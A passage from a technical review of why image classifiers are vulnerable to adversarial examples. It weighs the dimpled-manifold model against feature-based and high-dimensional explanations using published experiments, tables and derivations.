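A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, stayed almost perfectly accurate on the same adversarial examples. A step along the unused coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the closest point remains the closest. Extra normal directions therefore give the attacker an opportunity but are not enough to cause adversarial examples. The classifier's output must also change along those directions, as Melamed and colleagues proved it does for trained two-layer networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for the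 nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the wrong class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal directions. The last column below is the share expected for a random direction.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal directions | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
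| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The figures for codimensions 100 and 500 are weak evidence that perturbations tend to follow normal directions, since random directions do about as well or better. The figure for codimension 1 is far above chance, but the only normal direction there leads straight from one circle towards the other, and any sensible classifier's gradient should point that way. Codimension 10 gives the clearest evidence, though even there some of the perturbation may point towards the other circle.

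### Two concentric spheres

Networks can be fragile even when the data have no unused coordinate. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes of points on spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so the data fill nearly every dimension available and have only one normal direction at each point.

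They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD with a different projection that returned the point to its own sphere after each step, so its correct label could not change. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with the same search.

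The explanation is that a high-dimensional sphere has almost all its area near its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. A coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a typical size of 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, and that its errors are packed together around one pole, as far as possible from everything else. To hold 1% of the area, that cap has to reach down to a height of 2.33/√n, which is 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so most points are about 0.1 from an error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does better. For any model with error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

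Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires 4.65 standard deviations, so the error rate has to fall from 1% to about 2 in a million.

The bound holds for any model. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with one to eight hidden layers, and compared their error rates with their distances to the nearest error throughout training. All the networks were close to the largest distance the bound allows for their error rates, so the only way for them to become much more robust on this dataset is to make fewer errors.

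A network can avoid errors entirely. One of the three designs squares its hidden units, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. The classifier is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When it was trained on an unlimited supply of points, all its coefficients fell in this range and it had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points, most of its coefficients fell outside the range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random test points. The errors in the coefficients cancel for a typical input, but an attacker can search for an input where they don't.

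Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST images do not behave this way. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. For comparison, they made an artificial error set by cutting off the extreme 1% of images along the direction in which MNIST varies most. The average distance to that set was 6.6, so the network is about five times closer to its errors than its error rate requires. A cut along a direction of low variance put only 0.01% of the images in the error set, yet the average distance to it was 0.084. When data vary much more in some directions than in others, the direction of the boundary matters more than the number of errors, which favours Tanay and Griffin's explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, one that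 probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### The same photographs at higher resolution

MNIST and ImageNet differ in the subject of their pictures as well as the number of pixels, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pixel count. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* instead shrinks the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. It uses three datasets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network must attribute to one of ten image generators. The experimenters trained four network designs, each with no defence or one of three defences, on every dataset at every size, which gave 192 networks. For each network, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that fooled it on each image, and recorded the size that was enough for 90% of the images.

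The table gives the results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted from mean squared change. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Total L2 change, 64 pixels | Total L2 change, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.9 | 1.3 |

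In the larger images, the change to each value is smaller by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, so the perturbation is harder to see. The total L2 distance is greater, because there are 39 times as many values to change. Large images are therefore more vulnerable when measured by the change per value, but not by L2 distance.

These results fall between two predictions. If larger images only repeated the same patterns over more pixels, as in Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the change per value would stay the same. If trained networks followed the ‖x‖/√n rule of random ones, the total distance would stay the same and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25. In some undefended networks, the change per value fell by even more. For a ResNet-50 on the image generators, the total distance also fell, by almost half. That task probably depends on fine traces that shrinking removes, so higher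 resolution may add fragile features as well as dimensions.

One of the designs also suggests that the network's input size alone doesn't determine the required change per value. It uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original resolution, yet the required change per value still fell as the original resolution rose.

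Attacks that force a particular wrong class required, on average over target classes, roughly two to four times the mean squared change of an attack that accepts any wrong class, or 1.5 to 2 times the distance.

The study is sceptical of theorems that call adversarial examples inevitable. Its main example is a result by Shafahi and colleagues about images as points in a cube with sides of length 1. It assumes that no class is packed too densely, with U as the greatest density of the class in question. If the classifier gives that class less than half of the cube, then with probability at least

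1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

an image of the class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an image that is. For a fixed change per value, ε² grows in proportion to n, so the probability approaches 1 as images get larger, provided that U stays bounded.

For real images U does not stay bounded. The experimenters drew the smallest box around each class along its principal components and found that its volume shrank at least as fast as e^(−λn), with λ averaging 0.80 for seeds at 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 pixels. The density inside such a box is at least e^(λn), which overwhelms the other factor unless the mean squared change exceeds λ/π. At 32 pixels that is 0.25, or a typical change of half the brightness range. Real attacks need a mean squared change of about 0.0001 or less, and at that size the theorem's lower bound on the probability is negative, so it says nothing. (The volumes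 are rough, since each class had only a few hundred or a few thousand photographs and the experimenters had to multiply them by rotating, cropping and filtering.)

Small classes don't guarantee robustness either, because two small regions can lie next to each other. The experiments show a trend with resolution that the theorems cannot explain.

### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look for the explanation in the network rather than the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set has far more dimensions than the set of images a person would put in the class, and that it therefore fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

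To sample the set, they start from an image whose values are all drawn at random between 0 and 1. They move it along the gradient that raises the probability of the class, bring any value that leaves this range back into it, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

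participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and 3,071 others share the rest, the ratio is about 1.2, although the samples still vary in every direction. The other estimate, two nearest neighbours (2NN), compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median sample's second-closest neighbour is 2^(1/d) times as far away as its closest, which is 1.035 times for d = 20 and 1.0014 times for d = 500. In high dimensions, even a million samples are too sparse for this method, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

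| Images | Input values | Participation ratio | 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Inputs an ordinary ImageNet network assigns to one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

They found the same with CLIP, counting an image as a match if its similarity to the caption was at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". It was just as high for a caption of random letters, so a high ratio doesn't require a meaningful caption.

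To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points differ by 1/6 per coordinate in expected squared distance. The ellipsoid can cancel the difference in its own d directions, if it is large enough, but never in the other D − d. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random points (512). With d = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, although the formula gives about 11 for the radii they state. Both figures are well above 3, the largest squared L2 distance that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows, so the ellipsoid illustrates the trend and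 doesn't reproduce actual adversarial distances.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds by both estimates. The manifolds were also farther from the noise where the search started, and the squared distance travelled rose from near zero to about 600. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a 2NN estimate of about 150, far above the figures for photographs. Only a few of their classes, with ratios as low as 80, yielded samples that a person could recognise.

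### What the dimension estimates measure

One published objection is that a set can have many dimensions but little volume. A cube with sides of one half has as many dimensions as the unit cube, but in 3,072 dimensions it has only 2^(−3,072) of the volume. The ellipsoid formula likewise shows that an ellipsoid needs large radii as well as many dimensions to come close to most points. If a full-dimensional ellipsoid has R = 1, its expected squared distance from a random point is 468, hardly less than for a 20-dimensional one.

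A set can also be close to almost every point in a cube without having much volume. The resolution study's inequalities imply that a set of any shape filling a millionth of the unit cube lies within an L2 distance of 3.1 of at least 95% of the cube's points. By comparison, two random points in a CIFAR-10-sized cube are typically 22.6 apart. An ordinary network's perceptual manifold could therefore be near almost every noise image and still have a tiny volume. Salvatore and colleagues infer "exponentially many" extra images from the manifold's dimension, without measuring its volume.

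The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues count every input that a network accepts but only natural photographs for people. A person still sees a cat when a little noise covers the photograph, and noise can vary in every pixel. Faint noise is enough to raise the 2NN estimate, and strong noise around the object raises the participation ratio. By adding such noise, the critic got both estimators to give about 250 for images that a person would still recognise, which is the participation ratio of the most robust networks. Taken literally, the dimension is the same in all these cases. If a network gives an image a probability above 0.9 and its output changes continuously, it also accepts every image in some small ball around that one, so every non-empty perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions.

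The estimates depend heavily on where the search starts. When the critic started from images of a single uniform colour instead of noise, the participation ratio was about 3, which is the number of values that specify a colour, and the 2NN estimate was about 13. A million images of plain noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because finite sampling lowers the value slightly from 3,072. The 3,060 for an ordinary network is therefore almost exactly the figure for its starting points, which the search barely had to move.

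That is a real finding about the network, but it concerns distance. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported something similar. In 75% of attempts, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a single gradient step changed random noise so that a network assigned it to the chosen class with a probability of at least one half.

The comparison of 18 networks is more reliable because all of them underwent the same procedure, but its interpretation is less certain. A robust network changes its output slowly, so the search has to move the noise a long way. The further it moves in directions that raise the same class's probability, the less of the original noise is left. This would lower the participation ratio even if dimension had no influence on robustness. The threshold adds to the effect because robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%.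 Most of those photographs therefore fall outside the network's own perceptual manifold, and the search must find something more extreme. None of the networks had been trained to have a low dimension. Training one that way and then attacking it would test more directly whether robustness requires low dimension.

### Common ground with the dimpled-manifold model

Tanay and Griffin's explanation is the closest to that of Shamir and colleagues. In both, the boundary separates the classes well on the data but comes too close to them in directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin's boundary is flat and tilted, so it crosses the data only once, gets farther from them on either side of the crossing, and cannot separate classes arranged like a chessboard. Dimples let the boundary separate such classes. Shamir and colleagues also attribute the boundary's position to the ordinary course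 of training rather than to overfitting.

Shamir and colleagues explain a large normal derivative with essentially the same sum as Goodfellow and colleagues, restricted to the normal directions. With a codimension in the thousands, a boundary can also be close in many perpendicular directions at once, as Paiton and colleagues observed, but neither the linear account nor the codimension argument predicts that it will be.

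Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, so adversarial examples don't have to lie off the data manifold. A sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, whereas the estimated dimension of photographs is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than their number of pixel values. The result therefore doesn't refute the dimpled-manifold model for photographs, but it shows that a network can be fragile for a different reason.

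Perceptual manifolds resemble Shamir and colleagues' regions of pseudo-cats and pseudo-guacamole. Salvatore and colleagues expect that these regions must shrink for a network to become robust, but in the dimpled-manifold model the boundary only has to move away from the data. For example, with the score sin(πx) + cz, lowering c from 20 to 1 increases the distance from the middle of a red stretch to the boundary from 0.05 to almost 0.5, while the points labelled red still fill half the plane.

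## Are adversarial perturbations really off the manifold?

The dimpled-manifold model and the high-dimensional accounts both predict that adversarial perturbations lie at nearly a right angle to the data manifold, so their predictions differ only in degree. If training builds a steep slope specifically in the normal directions, adversarial perturbations should point away from the manifold more sharply than random vectors do. Shamir and colleagues tested this on three image sets and found it only on CIFAR-10.

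### Attacks along and across the surface

Shamir and colleagues used their autoencoders to find the tangent directions at each image. They then ran ordinary PGD under an L2 limit, stopped as soon as the network's predicted class changed, and split the perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The norm ratio R is the length of the full perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. They also added only the on-manifold part to the image and recorded what share of the full change in scores it produced.

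In another experiment, they projected the gradient at each step of the attack onto either the tangent or the normal directions of the estimated surface, then scaled it to the step length. The attack could therefore move only along the surface or only away from it, and they compared how far it had to go in each case.

They used a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. To keep the autoencoders simple, they trained the CIFAR-10 one only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. They tested correctly classified images from those classes. The table gives attack distances as multiples of the unrestricted distance, which averaged about 1.0 on MNIST, 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

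| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio R, measured | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Norm ratio of a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| On-manifold share of the effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance for on-manifold attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Distance for off-manifold attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The last three rows seem to strongly support the model. Attackers confined to the surface have to move about four to six times as far, while confining them to directions off the surface makes almost no difference. But on MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lie closer to the surface than random vectors would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier already works well on it, but that explanation does not extend to ImageNet.

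### Three results from one number

As before, g is the gradient of the margin, with on-manifold and off-manifold parts g_on and g_off. An unrestricted attack has the norm ratio R = ‖g‖/‖g_on‖. If the margin is close to linear over these distances, R determines all the other results.

The on-manifold part of the perturbation is proportional to g_on, and its effect on the margin is proportional to ‖g_on‖². The full perturbation's effect is proportional to ‖g‖². Hence

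on-manifold share of the effect = ‖g_on‖² / ‖g‖² = 1/R²

By the first-order estimate, an attack that can use only the tangent directions has to travel R times as far. For an attack that can use only the normal directions, Pythagoras gives ‖g_off‖ = ‖g‖√(1 − 1/R²), so

off-manifold distance / unrestricted distance = 1/√(1 − 1/R²)

With R = 3.68, the share is 1/13.5 = 7.4%, the on-manifold distance is 3.68 times the unrestricted one, and the off-manifold distance is 1.04 times. The same calculation for all three datasets comes close to the measurements:

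| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold share: implied by R / measured | 7.4% / 8% | 3.2% / 4% | 3.3% / 2% |
| On-manifold distance: implied by R / measured | 3.68 / 3.64 | 5.59 / 6.23 | 5.5 / 5.70 |
| Off-manifold distance: implied by R / measured | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.01 | 1.02 / 1.02 |

The largest gap in distance, on CIFAR-10, may be partly due to the large steps the on-manifold attack took. Each step was 1.2, while the average distance the attack needed was only 1.87.

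The projections and the restricted attacks therefore count as one piece of evidence, not three. Their agreement confirms that the scores are nearly linear at this scale, but it doesn't strengthen the case for dimples, which depends on whether R is larger than it would be under other explanations.

### A random subspace of the same size

Confining an attack to any small set of directions makes it harder. Measuring how much of the on-manifold penalty is due to the manifold therefore requires running the same attack in a subspace of the same dimension that is unrelated to the data. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran attacks of this kind on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They confined PGD to random subspaces, drawing a new one for each image. Some subspaces allowed changes only to a random selection of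 pixel values, and others were spanned by random perpendicular vectors.

For L2 attacks, the success rate depended almost entirely on the allowed distance multiplied by √(k/n), where k is the dimension of the subspace and n that of the input. An attacker restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace therefore needs √(n/k) times the distance an unrestricted attacker needs. Under an L-infinity limit, the factor rises to n/k. Someone who can alter only a random 1% of the pixel values needs ten times the L2 distance but a hundred times the L-infinity limit.

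The L2 penalty for restricting an attack to a random subspace equals the norm ratio of a random direction. With the code sizes that Shamir and colleagues used, it is 7 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. The penalties for their on-manifold attacks were 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. So most of the penalty for staying on the manifold comes from having so few directions to choose from, and on MNIST the tangent directions were considerably better for the attacker than random ones.

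On MNIST, the average tangent direction accounts for (7/3.68)² = 3.6 times as much of the squared gradient as the average direction in the input space. The ratio is 1.4 on ImageNet and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

### Whether chance is the right comparison

A defender of the dimpled-manifold model can reply that critics who rely on the comparison with chance have already conceded the main point. Attacks confined to the normal directions succeed at almost the same distance as unrestricted ones. If the boundary were a set of upright walls, the score wouldn't change in the normal directions, R would be 1, and these attacks would never succeed. A network that is equally sensitive in every direction is sensitive in thousands of directions in which the data hardly vary, and that also needs explaining.

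The reply gets stronger when we consider how training changes the gradient. An untrained network's gradient is roughly random, so its R starts near the chance level. To fit the labels, training has to make the score steeper along the surface. If it made the tangent slope ten times steeper on CIFAR-10 and left the normal slope unchanged, R would fall from 4.9 to 1.1. So if R is still about 5 after training, the normal slope must have grown by roughly the same factor as the tangent slope.

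This argument counts against the idea that the normal slope is only left over from random initialization, as in the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues. But it doesn't show that dimples are the cause. The feature view also predicts growing slopes outside the estimated surface, because an autoencoder with a short code leaves out informative patterns that vary only slightly. The argument also holds only if the estimated tangent directions are close to the true ones.

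### How good the tangent directions are

Shamir and colleagues note that their autoencoders may use too many dimensions, which would make the measured R too small. They are right, but using fewer dimensions (a smaller k) also raises the R expected by chance. More seriously, surplus dimensions can prevent the test from detecting any preference.

Pope and colleagues' highest estimates of the intrinsic dimension were 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet. Haldar and colleagues also made estimates for individual CIFAR-10 classes, which ranged from 8 to 22 for planes and from 11 to 26 for cars, the two classes in the autoencoder's training set. Yet the autoencoder's code has 128 numbers. Suppose that its tangent space contains all 26 true tangent directions and 102 spare ones that point at random among the normal directions. Now take a network whose gradient is exactly perpendicular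 to the true surface, which is the most extreme result the dimpled-manifold model could hope for. The spare directions pick up part of that gradient by accident, and the measured ratio is

R = √((3,072 − 26) / (128 − 26)) ≈ 5.5

The value would be 4.9 for a network with no preference and 5.5 for perfect perpendicularity. The measured value is 5.59.

| | Code size | R with no preference | R with an exactly perpendicular gradient | R measured |
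|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 7.0 | 16 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.59 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.48 | 6.52 | 5.5 |

By this estimate, the CIFAR-10 result is as high as the model allows, but it is close enough to chance that other causes could produce it. The ImageNet test could not have detected a preference. Its code also has more numbers than there were training photographs, since ImageNet has at most 1,300 per class. Only the MNIST test could have shown a large preference for the normal directions, and its result went the other way.

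Reconstruction error adds to the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues take the tangent directions from a reconstruction that lies on average 7.88 from the image, 26 times as far as the attack moves it. For a surface with radius of curvature ρ, the tangent turns by about e/ρ radians over a distance e. To keep the turn below 10 degrees over a distance of 7.88, ρ has to exceed 45. The entire cube of possible CIFAR-10 images measures only 55 from corner to opposite corner, so the surface would have to be almost flat across most of the input space. (If the smaller gap of 0.55 implied by their mean squared error is the right one, a radius of 3.2 is enough, which is much easier to believe.)

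A tangent space that has turned too far is effectively a random subspace, so R moves towards the chance level regardless of the network. Such random errors can hide a real preference, but they can't push R well below chance, so they don't explain the MNIST result. Systematic errors might explain it. A decoder's changes to an image probably concentrate on the object, and so do L2 perturbations. The two could therefore overlap more than random vectors would, even if the decoder had the local directions wrong. A simple check would be to measure R against the tangent space of a different image from the same class.

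There is also a systematic error in the opposite direction. Shamir and colleagues expect image compression to work mainly by discarding fine detail. But real photographs vary in their fine detail, so a perturbation that alters it can count as off-manifold even though it follows a direction in which the data vary.

### Artificial data on a known surface

To avoid these problems, Shamir and colleagues also built data lying on a surface they knew exactly. For each example, they drew 128 latent numbers between 0 and 1 and set the label by whether the average of those numbers was below one half. They converted the latent numbers into 3,072 input values in three ways. In the linear version, each value was a weighted sum of a few latent numbers. The trigonometric version passed each sum through a sine wave with its own frequency and phase, and the polynomial version used polynomials of degree up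 to 20. For fully connected networks trained on these data, they calculated R from a single gradient step.

| Data | Test accuracy | R | Angle to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 | about 1° |
| Trigonometric | 94% | 32.8 | 88.3° |
| Polynomial | 93% | 18.1 | 86.8° |
| Random direction | – | 4.9 | 78° |

The two curved surfaces give the best evidence that adversarial perturbations can point disproportionately in the normal directions. The ratios are four to seven times the chance level, and they can't be an artifact of an autoencoder because none was used. The perturbations also weren't moving examples toward nearby examples of the other class. In the trigonometric data, the closest pair of examples was 25 apart, but a step of about 0.5 moved an example across the boundary, with at least 90% confidence on both sides.

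Still, a large R can come from a gentle tangent slope as well as a steep normal one. A sine wave with many cycles stretches the surface, so a small change in the latent numbers covers a long distance in the input space. With ten cycles, the typical stretch is about 22-fold. The score then needs to change only slightly per unit of distance along the surface, and R rises even if the normal slope stays the same.

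In the linear data, by contrast, the averages of the 128 latent numbers mostly lie within 0.03 of one half, so the classes are close together and the score has to change steeply between them. Shamir and colleagues explain the ratio of 1 by saying that a network gains nothing from dimples when a flat boundary already separates the classes. The result means that the normal slope is dozens of times smaller than the tangent slope, but not necessarily zero.

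R compares two slopes, but fragility depends only on how steep the normal slope is relative to the margin. In the trigonometric data, the distance of 0.5 shows that the normal slope was steep by this measure too. But untrained networks are already fragile at a scale of the typical input length divided by √n, which is about 0.6 for these data, so training may not have brought the boundary any closer. The results for Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles, the other case with a known surface, also favour the normal directions, though mainly at low codimension.

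*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports an experiment that changes the gradients directly, which gives better evidence about the cause of fragility. On a predefined data manifold, aligning a model's gradients with a chosen set of the main variations in the data made the model more robust to gradient-based attacks. This suggests that the part of the gradient outside those variations causes some of the fragility. Resistance to these attacks is limited evidence, however, because training that reshapes gradients can also leave the attacks without a slope to follow.

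### Adversarial examples that stay on the surface

An attack along the surface may not produce an adversarial example. The network learns from training data where the classes meet along the surface, so its boundary there should roughly match a person's. A perturbation that changes the network's label will therefore tend to change the person's label too. Haldar and colleagues call on-manifold attacks "natural" for this reason.

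Shamir and colleagues' pictures fit this description, at least for digits. When they restricted the attack to the tangent directions, a 7 gained a loop at the top and looked like a 9 to people. The off-manifold attack on the same digit only added a haze. Even the small on-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation was often interpretable. In one case it darkened the strokes that an 8 would have to lose to become a 2.

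The CIFAR-10 pictures are less convincing. Shamir and colleagues see one plane turning into a ship as the grass becomes blue, and another plane taking on the shape and colours of a bird. Their autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, so there is no reason to expect its surface to contain ships or birds. On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes are too small to notice because they are spread over 150,528 values.

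If the altered 7 really is a 9, the network's new answer is right. Some of the on-manifold distances in the experiments are therefore distances to images whose class has really changed. On average, the distance would be longer to an on-manifold adversarial example that still has its original label.

Some adversarial examples do stay on the manifold. According to Shamir and colleagues' summary, Stutz and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial examples generally leave the manifold and argued that those that stay on it are generalisation errors. An altered image that stays on the manifold could have appeared in the test set, so a network that misclassifies it has made an ordinary mistake, though one found by a search rather than by random sampling. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on concentric spheres are of this kind.

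The fix depends on whether the errors lie on or off the manifold. More training data of the usual kind should reduce on-manifold errors, because new examples can land where the errors are. It does not directly correct a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, because no natural images lie off the manifold. Finding some adversarial examples on the manifold therefore does not refute an explanation of those off it.

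### Seven directions out of 784

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the network rather than the data to find the important directions. Near any input, a ReLU network acts as a linear map plus a constant. Johnson and Rim split this map into a part that is the same for all inputs and a correction that depends on which units are active. Each layer of ReLUs contributes one input direction to the correction. To find it, they take the difference between the layer's values before and after the ReLU and pass it back through the weights of the earlier layers. After they rewrite its pooling steps as ReLUs, their MNIST network has seven such directions for each image.

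Johnson and Rim attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and allowed perturbations up to a tenth of the image's length. The attack succeeded on 28.0% of the test images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.4%. They conclude that the seven directions account for roughly two thirds of the adversarial effect.

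Removing the seven directions undid two thirds of the successful attacks but reduced the change in scores by a smaller share, because many of the perturbations had only just crossed the boundary and a modest reduction was enough to bring them back. The size of that reduction can be estimated from the same attack with smaller limits. It succeeded on 11.1% of images with a limit of 7.5% of the image's length and on about 4% with a limit of 5%, so the 9.2% success rate after the removal corresponds to a limit of about 7%. Removing the seven directions therefore weakened the attack about as much as cutting its length by 30%. By the linear approximation, these directions account for roughly 30% of the change in scores, more than thirty times the 0.9% expected of seven random directions.

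Moving an image straight along one of the seven directions was less effective. Even with steps up to three times the original limit, it fooled the network on only 7.8% of images, compared with 1.9% for random vectors.

A small number of dimensions is unremarkable in itself, because to first order a single direction, the gradient, accounts for the whole effect at any one image. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the observation that attackers who can only query a network find adversarial perturbations in surprisingly few queries, which in effect confines their search to a small subspace. Johnson and Rim add a way to find sensitive directions from the pattern of active units without calculating an input gradient.

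Johnson and Rim did not compare their seven directions with the data manifold, so their result doesn't show whether the directions are tangent or normal to it. We can guess from Shamir and colleagues' MNIST measurements, in which 16 estimated tangent directions accounted for about 7% of the effect. If the two MNIST networks are alike in this respect, seven directions that account for 30% must lead largely off the estimated manifold. Projecting Johnson and Rim's directions onto the tangent space at the same images would test this with little computation.

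### An experiment that would decide

The natural-image tests fail mainly because nobody knows the true tangent directions, and the artificial tests use data that look nothing like photographs. A generator of realistic images would avoid both problems. Pope and colleagues used one with ten free inputs to check their dimension estimates. Changing those inputs one at a time gives the exact tangent directions at every image, with no reconstruction error and no extra dimensions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the chance level would be √(3,072/10) ≈ 17.5, and R could be as high as numerical precision allows if the gradient were perpendicular to the manifold.

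A fixed rule should determine the labels from the ten inputs, so that the true class of every point on the surface is known. Researchers could then train ordinary convolutional networks and record the tangent slope, the normal slope and the margin from the first training step. They would also have to measure R against random subspaces and tangent spaces from other images, because a gradient that merely follows the object could make R misleading.

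The explanations predict different curves. If the normal slope is left over from the random initialization, it should stay constant while the tangent slope and the margin grow, and R should fall well below 17.5. The dimpled-manifold model predicts that training steepens the normal slope enough to keep the boundary close as the margin grows. R should then stay above the chance level on tasks that need a complicated boundary along the surface, and drop towards 1 on a task that a flat boundary can solve, as it did for the linear data.

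Testing the feature view requires one more change to the data. The experimenters could add a faint pattern whose strength varies slightly and predicts the label. This would create an eleventh tangent direction, although an autoencoder would probably miss it. If networks are fragile because they use such patterns, the gradient should turn towards this direction, and R should fall when the pattern is counted as part of the surface. Making the pattern's strength vary independently of the label should then make the networks more robust. If they stay just as fragile, and their perturbations still point away from all eleven directions more than chance predicts, the steep slope must come from the way training places the boundary rather than from information in the images.

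## What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool. The dimpled-manifold model and the feature view differ on what the networks lose as a result, so retraining a network offers another way to compare them.

Before each update, an attack such as PGD searches for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The network then learns the correct label y for the perturbed image. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

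E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Johnson and Rim note that adversarial training has held up, while many other defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Using K attack steps per update makes training take roughly K times as much compute.

### Deeper dimples or different patterns

Shamir and colleagues suppose that the attack moves each training image straight off the manifold by 2ε, half to reach the boundary and half to get well past it. The moved image keeps its correct label, so the boundary has to move back by about 2ε. The moved images are still very close to the manifold, so the clinging phase hardly changes. The boundary keeps its overall shape, but its dimples get deeper.

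The direct evidence for the dimpled-manifold account of adversarial training is a pair of drawings. They show two networks with the same design and starting weights that learned to classify points on a flat sheet inside a cube. One was trained normally and the other against a single-step attack, and the second had deeper dimples in its decision boundary. However, height above the sheet carries no information about the class, so these data contain no fragile feature that the second network could have stopped using.

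The predictions differ in the two-coordinate examples from earlier sections. In the score sin(πx) + cz, deeper dimples mean a smaller c. In the score x₁ + 40x₂, the second coordinate is a fragile feature, and a robust classifier must give it less weight. Against L2 changes of up to 0.25, the best linear classifier is roughly x₁ + 0.43x₂. It gets 78% of attacked inputs right, compared with 1% for x₁ + 40x₂.

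| | sin(πx) + cz, at x = 0.25 | x₁ + wx₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight | c from 20 to 1 | w from 40 to 0.43 |
| Angle of the gradient to the first coordinate | 84° to 24° | 89° to 23° |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 85% |

The gradient turns by almost the same amount in both examples. Both views therefore predict that a robust network's gradient will point more along directions in which images visibly vary, and that its adversarial perturbations will look more like the target class.

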